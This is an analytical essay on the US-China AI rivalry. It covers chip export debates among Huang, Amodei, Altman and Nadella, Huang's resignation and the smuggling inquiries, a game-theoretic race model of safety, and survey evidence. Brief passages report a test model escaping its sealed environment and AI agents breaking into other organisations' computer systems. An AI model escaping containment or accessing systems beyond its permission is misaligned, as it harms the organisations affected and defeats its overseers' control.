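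Patel's main objection was that extra chips help China even if it already has a lot of them. By some estimates, he said, China can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. He argued that American laboratories therefore reach dangerous abilities first and can use that lead to help companies fix their software, as Anthropic was then doing with Mythos. More chips also allow more copies of a model to run at once, he said, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

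A rough calculation suggests that each of them is right about a different thing. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told his investors that four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip, so two million would match about half a million of Nvidia's, depending on which Nvidia chip he meant. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 H100s for three months. China could probably find that many chips for one important model, if it could make them work together reliably. But serving millions of users, or running millions of automated hackers, takes chips continuously, and China would still be short. Huang said in the interview that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. If so, extra chips would matter more to China than he acknowledges.

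Patel also challenged Huang's argument about software, pointing out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones in China, but Chinese companies came to dominate both markets. He added that American laboratories already run their models on several makers' chips. Huang answered that a driver can change brands in a day, whereas moving software from one kind of chip to another takes a lot of time and effort. Both points seem right, for different customers. Anthropic has the engineers to use chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but a small company in Kenya, the kind of customer Huang worries about losing, will probably use whatever works immediately.

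Patel also asked how China could both do without Nvidia's chips and want them so badly. Huang said that people who can't get the better product buy the only one available. His answer is consistent, but it implies that Nvidia's chips would help Chinese laboratories. When Patel pressed him, Huang said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thinks the gain to American technology outweighs the drawbacks, and he dismissed Patel's comparison of chips to enriched uranium as "a lousy analogy".

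Huang has described the AI race in different ways. In July he told Axios that AI was not "a race with an endpoint", because both countries would still be there and would keep using it. In December, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee, "America must win the global AI competition." The two remarks are compatible if winning means staying ahead, and he had already told Patel in April that he wanted the United States to win. His policy did not change. In the statement he called for the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology, for Americans to have the most advanced chips first, and for open models. At the hearing he said that cutting ties with China would "immediately concede 40-50-60% of the world", according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026).

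### Huang's resignation and the chip inquiries

Huang had lost and regained his job before he testified. On 12 November, Nvidia announced his resignation, which he now says followed a breach of the company's code of conduct. The company rejected his offer to return on 17 November, but the board reinstated him on 23 November. President Trump had campaigned for his return and afterwards told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do," according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*.

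Huang has admitted several facts relevant to the inquiries. On 3 December he publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers have been getting Nvidia's chips into China, which he and the company had long denied. According to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he also said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought from Nvidia. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, which continued after he knew of Nvidia's decision to stop the sales. He held a security clearance, which requires reporting foreign contacts, but did not report this one. He says his lawyers told him he didn't have to.

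US officials allege that Alice Huang had contact with China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he never believed she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. Investigators are examining whether Megaspeed sent chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang told senators he had found no proof of it, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*.

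The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia, but a person familiar with the matter says the company is not a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, accuses Nvidia of "a pattern of disregard for national security". Trump says the government has no evidence that Huang did anything unlawful, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approves Nvidia's sales to China, is due to testify to senators on 17 December.

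Huang said at the hearing that it was "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where Nvidia's chips end up. This admission weakens his policy even if investigators never prove anything about Megaspeed. He wants to sell China some chips and reserve the best for Americans, which works only if somebody can keep track of the best ones. Nvidia has started using software to detect smuggling, which may help. His argument about Huawei doesn't depend on whether chips are smuggled.

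### Amodei's case for withholding them

In July 2026, while officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. Amodei replied in a post on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban, and he described two dangers.

He most fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has. That government could use them to gain permanent military superiority, or to repress its own people far more deeply than is possible now. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the People's Liberation Army, for drones, and the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

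He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious faults. He thinks open weights can make this worse because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei therefore proposes three other measures. The United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and should stop them from being smuggled there. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets a laboratory build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Those tests would need to be global, so China would have to agree to them. He thinks this may be possible, because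 China doesn't want AI-made biological weapons either.

His argument about chips depends on timing. In early 2025 he told the ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. He also hoped that a lead of, say, two years would let American laboratories spend six months making their models safe. In January 2026 he rejected the idea that chip sales would make China dependent. Beijing will build its own chip industry anyway, he wrote, and selling it chips in the meantime only gives it "a big boost". When Patel made a similar argument to Huang, Huang asked which years were supposed to be critical.

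Chip controls address Amodei's fear of military superiority better than his fear of repression. Military superiority depends on the gap between the two countries, which controls can widen. A police state can read its citizens' messages with a model worse than America's, as long as the model is good enough and the state has enough chips to run it on a great many messages. Controls could limit the number of chips, but Chinese models trail the frontier by only about half a year, so they may already be good enough.

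He mainly fears that a Chinese lead in AI could become permanent military superiority. If that is possible, Chinese officials have the same reason to fear an American lead, and they can read his argument in his posts.

Anthropic sells closed models and loses some customers to cheap Chinese ones. Chip controls slow the Chinese developers. Safety tests would also burden open-weight models more than closed ones if Amodei is right that open-weight models are riskier. A ban on Chinese models would help Anthropic more directly than chip controls or safety tests, but Amodei opposes one.

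### Altman, Nadella and the others

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the contest as one between democracies and authoritarian governments, according to *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026). His view on chips is closer to Huang's. In August 2025 he said, "I'm worried about China," but doubted that export controls would work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won’t hold back*.

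Sam Altman went further in a Politico interview this October, which appears in abridged Chinese translation in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026). He said that officials treat chips like uranium centrifuges, but that a laboratory can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a cable. He wants the United States to have the strongest models and the most compute, but objects to a policy that benefits only Americans.

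The point about cables is a good objection to rules based only on where chips are. But it supports restricting remote use of chips as much as it supports having no restrictions, and a month later Washington chose to restrict remote use. A country that receives the weights also needs chips to run them.

OpenAI's lobbying seems to have moved the same way. In March 2025 the company supported "strict export controls" on China. The policy framework it proposed in June 2026 had one line about strengthening controls and did not name China. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that, according to congressional aides and lobbyists, the company has since gone quiet on the subject. Nvidia finalised a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre that OpenAI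 will lease. Anthropic supports several of the chip bills in Congress and left a large trade group in September because the group wanted to soften them.

OpenAI signed the July letter in favour of open weights, but its executives have sounded less relaxed about Chinese models. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said in October that companies would want to use "more Western models on the cyber front", according to Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026). Dean Ball, who works on strategy at the company, wrote in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* reported that he later said he wasn't asking the government to discourage Chinese AI, and that OpenAI said his views were not its own.

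OpenAI also seems open to some form of international oversight. In September one of its executives was "cautiously optimistic" about working with China and called communication a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China on AI*). Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* relays an account from The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Altman told his staff about three possible futures for very powerful AI. He seemed to prefer an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another of the futures was a joint laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, which Altman called the "Demis" plan after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

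Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is the most comfortable with Chinese models. In a July interview with CNN, he said that many of them run on American companies' clouds around the world, where customers can monitor, test and retrain them. He expects the United States to win as long as other countries trust its technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman warns against ‘very bad’ AI monopolies*. Microsoft earns money from hosting and owns about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, so it gains from both open and closed models.

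There is less public evidence of some other leaders' views. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Alex Karp's Palantir signed the July letter, but it doesn't mention China, so their signatures show only that the companies oppose hasty limits on open weights. Elon Musk's signature on a petition to reinstate Huang shows even less about his view of China.

Liang, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Joe Tsai of Alibaba have said more about customers, chips and reputation than about America as a rival state. This is only weak evidence of goodwill, because a Chinese executive who called America an enemy would frighten foreign customers, and one who contradicted Beijing would risk trouble with the government.

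State media are blunter. In *Absurd questions, political witch hunt*, Liu (2026) reports that Chinese analysts compared Huang's Senate hearing to the anti-communist witch hunts of the McCarthy era.

| Leader | Term used | Chip sales to China | Chinese models | Talks | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Adversary, but not enemy | Sell, with Americans first in line for the best | Americans should use the good ones | Researchers should talk and agree on forbidden uses | Sells the chips |
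| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Adversary; authoritarian threat | Sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment | No ban; test the most capable | Sceptical, but would try, especially on biological weapons | Sells closed models; controls slow Chinese rivals |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Authoritarian rival | Doubts that controls work | OpenAI supports open weights but prefers Western models for cybersecurity | Reportedly favours an inspection body | Sells closed models; Nvidia is an investor and supplier |
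| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Competitor | – | Run on American clouds, where customers can test them | – | Hosts open models; owns part of OpenAI |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | – | Says compute is scarce | Publishes weights | – | Needs chips; sells access to its models |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | – | – | Publishes weights to find customers | – | Sells access and charges large hosts |
| Joe Tsai, Alibaba | – | – | Says open source raises demand for AI | – | Sells cloud computing and designs chips |

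*A dash means that the leader's statements described above give no clear view.*

### Evidence for the adversary view

Calling China an adversary requires showing that its gains may threaten American security, not that it has already attacked anyone with AI. Amodei's post relies on two official statements. Vice President Vance said in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, spy agencies and surveillance. The American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment found that other powers' progress in AI was challenging American economic and security advantages. Vance gave no specific example in that statement, and the assessment's finding would be true of any strong competitor.

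The known cyberattacks are also largely inconclusive. Anybody can download a DeepSeek model, so its use against South Korean banks doesn't show whether the Chinese state was involved. Smuggling is better evidence, since Huang now admits it. It shows that buyers in China will evade American law to obtain these chips, but not what they did with them.

A better argument for the adversary view is what the Chinese state can do. Its intelligence services can demand help from companies, and its army can run published models privately. The state could also order a laboratory to secretly train a model for it, which is the case Amodei worries about most. An army that used AI well would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of detailed public evidence is only slightly reassuring. It would be unwise to assume that China's armed forces ignore a technology that the country's factories and banks already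 use.

There is much weaker evidence that every Chinese gain is an American loss. American companies have cut costs by using Chinese models, and Hugging Face used one to investigate the July break-in. Supporters of a harder line can reply that these gains are trivial next to a military defeat, but weighing gains against that risk means treating China as an adversary rather than an enemy.

### What trade and research contact have achieved

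Huang argues for trade because he expects chip sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The sales did so for a time, but Chinese laboratories have since been moving to Huawei chips. Huang blames American controls for the shift, while Amodei says Beijing wanted its own chips anyway.

Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's most advanced, has been a small test. The Trump administration approved its sale to Chinese buyers around the beginning of 2026, on conditions that included enough supply for Americans. In August Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted some purchases, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In the 11 days between Huang's resignation and return, Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping the chip to China.

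Beijing's restriction is awkward for Huang because a strategy of making a customer dependent is unlikely to work once the customer has noticed. The investment adviser Louis-Vincent Gave has compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's. Huang could answer that Beijing learned from years of American controls not to rely on Nvidia, and that a reliable supplier would have kept more of the market. That is plausible, but even if the sales resumed tomorrow, Chinese officials would know that Washington might stop them again.

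Trade has benefited the United States more in cloud computing. When a foreign customer uses a Chinese model through Microsoft or Amazon, an American company gets some of the revenue and an American regulator has jurisdiction over the host. Nadella's argument therefore looks better supported than Huang's, though it concerns a different product.

Contact between American and Chinese AI researchers has hardly been tested fairly. Huang calls it "glaringly missing". Amodei said in 2025 that, as he understood it, an American government delegation had found little interest in AI safety on the Chinese side, but a single government visit is a poor test of contact between scientists. Researchers in both countries do read each other's papers and download each other's models. This has spread useful techniques in both directions, but there is no clear sign that it has changed how either government uses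 AI. Amodei has also said he would be glad if DeepSeek copied Anthropic's safety methods.

### What an interest does and doesn't show

In December 2025 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, discounted Huang's advice on chip sales because of Huang's wealth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Kennedy had reason to be careful, because Huang would probably favour selling chips to China whether or not it was good for the United States. Huang's support is therefore weak evidence that the sales are a good idea, but that doesn't make him wrong, and other people can check the reasons he gives. For example, Huawei does sell a rival chip, whatever Huang's financial interest in Nvidia.

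Amodei's support for chip controls is also weak evidence that they are wise, because Anthropic gains when its Chinese rivals slow down. But his claim that Chinese laboratories are short of chips is probably right, because Liang, who has the opposite interest, told DeepSeek's investors the same thing.

A speaker's interest also suggests what they are likely to leave out. Huang said little to Patel about what China would do with better chips, and Amodei doesn't mention in his July post the customers and revenue that Huawei gains when Nvidia can't sell.

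Altman's motives are harder to judge. He publicly doubted chip controls in August 2025, while OpenAI still officially supported them and six months before Nvidia completed its $30 billion investment in the company, so he may simply believe what he says about chips. OpenAI went silent on the controls after the investment. The money, and what a lobbyist described to Politico as "no appetite to challenge the president", explain that silence better than they explain Altman's own views.

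## Whether the rivalry speeds up AI and weakens its safeguards

A common objection to treating China as an enemy is that fear of losing makes laboratories careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. The model supports the case for less hostile language, but also the case for the largest possible American lead.

### A race between two teams

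In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other side's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds the other side's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

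Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The follower can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, and the difference has to be larger than the lead. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower compares two values:

- letting the leader win: *s* × (1 − *e*)
- overtaking, with as much safety as still allows it to win: *s* − lead

Overtaking pays only if *s* is greater than lead/*e*. The leader can therefore be as safe as lead/*e* without provoking the follower. Safety can't go above 1, so:

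*s* = min(1, lead/*e*)

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, using Δ for the lead. If both teams start out careful and gradually cut their precautions, they stop cutting at this point.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

When the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety is 0.4, the follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by speeding up. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would get 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.3 by waiting.

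Halving the lead does as much harm as doubling the enmity. Chinese models that come close to American ones therefore add to the harm, as does language that makes each side dread the other's success. Nobody has measured the lead or the enmity on this scale, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

Calling China a competitor in effect assigns it a low enmity, while calling it an enemy assigns it a value near 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning about such high values from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They feared that officials who saw falling behind as unacceptable might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control". Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company that sold services to the Pentagon, and in January 2025 he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President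 Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

In the two-team formula, only the follower's enmity counts, because the follower decides whether to overtake. American laboratories are ahead, so the most important factor is how much Chinese laboratories and officials dread an American victory. Frightening language from Americans can increase that dread. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan opened with a line about a race for global dominance. When the plan was published, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safeguards, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect the formula predicts.

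### Where the model may not fit

In the model, only the winner gets a prize. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a more sceptical view, that if American laboratories achieved superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, just as other countries followed America in building the atomic bomb. If losers get nearly the same AI a few months later, they lose little by coming second, and their enmity should be low. Published weights strengthen this argument more for Americans, who can download whatever weights Chinese laboratories post, than for the Chinese, because the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed.

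The race in the model also has a finish line. The American action plan compares AI to the space race, but Lawfare, a site about national security law, points out that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. In a contest that goes on for decades, a laboratory that causes an accident may lose customers or face new laws, so it has more reason to be careful than a team in the model. But if AI starts to improve itself quickly, a short lead could become permanent, which would be something like a finish line.

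The simple formula assumes that every team knows how capable the others are. Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed cases where teams don't know this, and found that disaster is usually more likely when teams know more about capabilities. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities could each fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
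|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

*Calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

A team that doesn't know where it stands has to guess how much it would gain by cutting precautions, while one that knows it is narrowly behind can see exactly what it would take to win. The two countries know a good deal about each other, but not everything. Anyone can test a published Chinese model, but American companies have not yet released their strongest ones. People also misjudge the published evidence. More than a third of Americans told the Pew Research Center that China leads the world in AI (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). An American government that believed this would act as if it had no lead that would let it take more precautions. When teams are unsure who is ahead, the leader's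 own enmity also affects how many precautions it takes, so American hostility can directly weaken American safeguards.

Real races also have more than two teams. With full knowledge and an enmity of 1, the model's average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are mainly racing one another towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Recent releases fit their view. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models with unusually large jumps in hacking ability. Both companies were months ahead of China, but neither was far ahead of the other, and less hostility towards Beijing would not have widened the gap between them.

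### China as an argument against rules

The model is about teams dropping their own precautions, but in political debate people also use the race to argue that governments should not impose any. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up its logic as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks the sacrifice fails even to protect national security.

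Weakening safeguards to gain speed makes sense only if the added speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow companies down enough to matter, and if reaching the frontier sooner adds more to security than the extra risks take away. Abiri's best evidence suggests that a lead would not last. In one ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. American laboratories have pulled ahead again this year, but their lead is about half a year, which is too short to count as lasting.

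The evidence on whether rules slow companies down is thinner. Abiri relies partly on research into environmental rules, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness. AI companies release models every few months, so a delay that a carmaker would hardly notice could matter to them. The size of the delay depends on the rule. If a 30-day government test delayed every release by the full 30 days, it would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead, and less if the company did its own final checks at the same time. A rule about labelling AI-made pictures would cause almost no delay.

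Companies and investors do cite competition with China when lobbying on AI policy. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race, and the group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. Transformer describes both campaigns and reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's action plan. OpenAI cited the rivalry in asking for quicker data-centre construction, looser copyright rules and more government use of AI.

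In the same consultation, Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" and warned that energy shortages might push developers abroad. All these companies would have saved money or gained customers if Washington had agreed.

Warnings about China's AI efforts have sometimes been wrong. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer.

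It is harder to show that the argument changed any decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, and his adviser David Sacks later said that DeepSeek's R1 had proved Trump right. But DeepSeek released R1 that same day, and Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law.

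The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The failed ban shows that this doesn't always work. The Biden administration's record also complicates the critics' argument. Officials told Axios that beating China dominated the administration's thinking on AI, yet it still issued the safety order.

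The rivalry has also led to regulation. Washington has cited China to justify its chip controls, which are among the strictest regulations on any part of the AI industry. Fear of China therefore seems to encourage rules that keep technology from foreigners and discourage rules that slow American companies, especially when the companies themselves argue against those rules.

China has a milder version of the same pattern. In July 2023, Beijing dropped a requirement in its draft rules that every generative AI service get a licence in advance, but kept the security assessments and political censorship. Abiri cites scholars who link the change to competition with other countries, but the government also wanted growth at home, and it isn't clear from the rules alone which reason mattered more. Chinese AI companies must still file their algorithms with the state and keep their chatbots to "core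 socialist values". The description of Chinese industries as very lightly regulated in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, therefore fits the AI industry poorly.

### What a lead can buy

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that safety is a reason to race. He wrote that a country with a healthy lead, unlike one level with its rival, can "cash in" part of that lead to get safety right, for example by spending extra months on making a model behave as intended. It can also negotiate from strength and set the terms of an international safety system.

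The race model supports him, because in it a hostile policy can make the race safer if it widens the lead by a larger proportion than it raises the follower's enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.4, while a lead of 0.5 allows full precautions. If chip controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, safety still improves from 0.4 to 0.5. If enmity rises to 0.75 instead, safety stays at 0.4, and if it rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3.

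There has been one good real example of a lead over Chinese laboratories giving defenders extra time. Selected defenders had Anthropic's Mythos Preview for four to five months before Z.ai published a model with similar hacking ability. If Chinese laboratories had been as advanced as Anthropic in April, the defenders would have had no head start, though it is still uncertain how much they fixed in that time.

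Rivalry can also make AI laboratories more secure. A company that fears China has a reason to guard its model weights, because a spy who copied them would erase its lead. Guarding them also keeps them from criminals. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI cited national security when they asked federal agencies to build the ability to test powerful models and to share classified intelligence about threats. Abiri reports these requests as part of the companies' effort to seem essential to the country. They may well be essential, and government testing is useful whatever the motive for it.

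Some experts also think a faster race could make war less likely. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that quicker progress towards AGI could strengthen strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her paper for the possibility that advanced AI would help leaders avoid miscalculation in a crisis.

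Rendall and colleagues still reject the case for racing. They accept that it is reasonable to fear an enduring totalitarian regime armed with superintelligence, but they point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that China would stand by while the United States won. A government that expected its rival to gain permanent dominance might attack first or take risks like those of the Cuban missile crisis, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same reasoning to call a race to superintelligence self-defeating, because the more decisive the winner's advantage would be, the more reason the other side has to prevent anyone from gaining it.

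The possibility of war is a serious objection to a race for total dominance, but a much weaker one to keeping a lead of six months or a year, which American laboratories already have without a war. A more practical problem is that nobody requires the leader to use its lead for safety. In the model the leader always does, because the lead has no other use. A real company can use the time to widen its lead, win customers or please investors. It also has American rivals that may not wait, so it would give up its own position by pausing, even if the country could pause and stay ahead.

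Protecting a model's weights from theft does not stop the model from behaving badly, as OpenAI found in July when a test model escaped from its sealed environment. Secrecy can make such faults harder for outsiders to find. Rendall and colleagues make this point about public debate, and a paper published by Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university, adds that describing AI development as a race makes sharing information politically sensitive. China would benefit if Americans slowed down, but Rendall and colleagues, who have no such interest, agree about the secrecy.

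### Money and speed

The clearest sign that rivalry keeps AI moving fast came this September. After AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems, Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development. Trump refused, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He added that "we can put guardrails" on the technology, so he rejected a slowdown but not every safeguard. This case is stronger evidence than the companies' lobbying, because the people asking for restraint ran companies that would have lost money from it. Still, Trump had favoured light regulation all along and might have refused even without the rivalry with China.

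Rivalry has also brought in public money, but little compared with what companies spend. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is less than a quarter of one percent of the roughly $800 billion going into American data centres this year. Companies are building those data centres to win customers from each other, and would be building most of them even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry probably speeds up construction more by helping companies get permits and electricity than by bringing in public money.

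American hostility has slowed AI development in China, because chip controls have left Chinese laboratories short of compute. But the controls may eventually speed it up by building up Huawei. So far, rivalry has probably made American laboratories a little faster and Chinese ones slower, and it could have sped up or slowed the world's progress overall.

### What China is racing for

The argument that the US must hurry to develop AI assumes that China is trying to reach the most powerful AI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh's "The Most Dangerous Fiction", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, also questions whether the two countries are racing.

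The Chinese government's plans suggest that it isn't racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that China's main AI policy, AI Plus, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on getting AI into industry to help an economy with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The country's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through economies over decades. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state push towards AGI.

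The two governments also seem to have different strategies. JPMorganChase describes the American one as a bet on frontier models and the Chinese one as a bet on adoption, scale and machines that use AI. Publishing weights fits the Chinese strategy much better, since a government determined to build a decisive weapon first would be unlikely to let its companies release their best models for its rival to download.

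There is also evidence that China wants to reach the frontier. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology whose chips and basic software China must master. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in People's Daily that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have said they want to build AGI. This October the commerce ministry proposed export licences for models ranked in the world's top ten, which suggests that Beijing now considers the strongest models especially important.

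Some of China's restraint may also come from necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says a strategy of spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data. Chinese laboratories have few advanced chips, so putting all their resources into ever larger models would make little sense now, though it might make more sense if Huawei caught up with Nvidia. Published plans also wouldn't reveal a secret military programme.

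The claim that China isn't racing comes from a small group of writers. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the study behind Transformer's report, and Rendall and colleagues draw on his work. Transformer discloses that its largest funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Several of the plans these writers describe date from 2025, before this year's jumps in AI ability.

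The Chinese government seems to want AI to be widely used, while several Chinese laboratories are trying to build the most capable models they can with the chips they have. A country can stay half a year behind the frontier without a national project to overtake it. A sudden Chinese victory is therefore unlikely, and the United States probably has more room for caution than talk of a race implies. Rendall and colleagues fear that such talk could change this, because Chinese leaders who believe that America is racing for dominance may feel compelled to race too.

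### What surveys can and can't tell

Politicians may use race language because they think it persuades voters. To test whether it does, a survey would have to randomly assign people to read a description of China as either an enemy or a competitor, then ask them all about the same safety rule. No published experiment seems to have done exactly that.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* comes closest to testing how the idea of an AI race with China affects Americans. Years before ChatGPT, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read different news articles. One quoted a security official saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and another warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophe. But everyone in the survey, including people who read no article, was first told that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. The experiment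 can therefore compare the effects of different arguments about a race, but not isolate the effect of the idea itself. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* tests how portraying China as a threat affects Americans, but it covers foreign policy and attitudes towards Asian Americans, not AI.

In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53 percent did if another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent. Gallup seems to have asked the same people both questions, so some may have noticed the change and adjusted their answer because they thought they were supposed to. The questions were also about weapons, where the case for matching a rival is stronger than it is for dropping safety tests on a chatbot.

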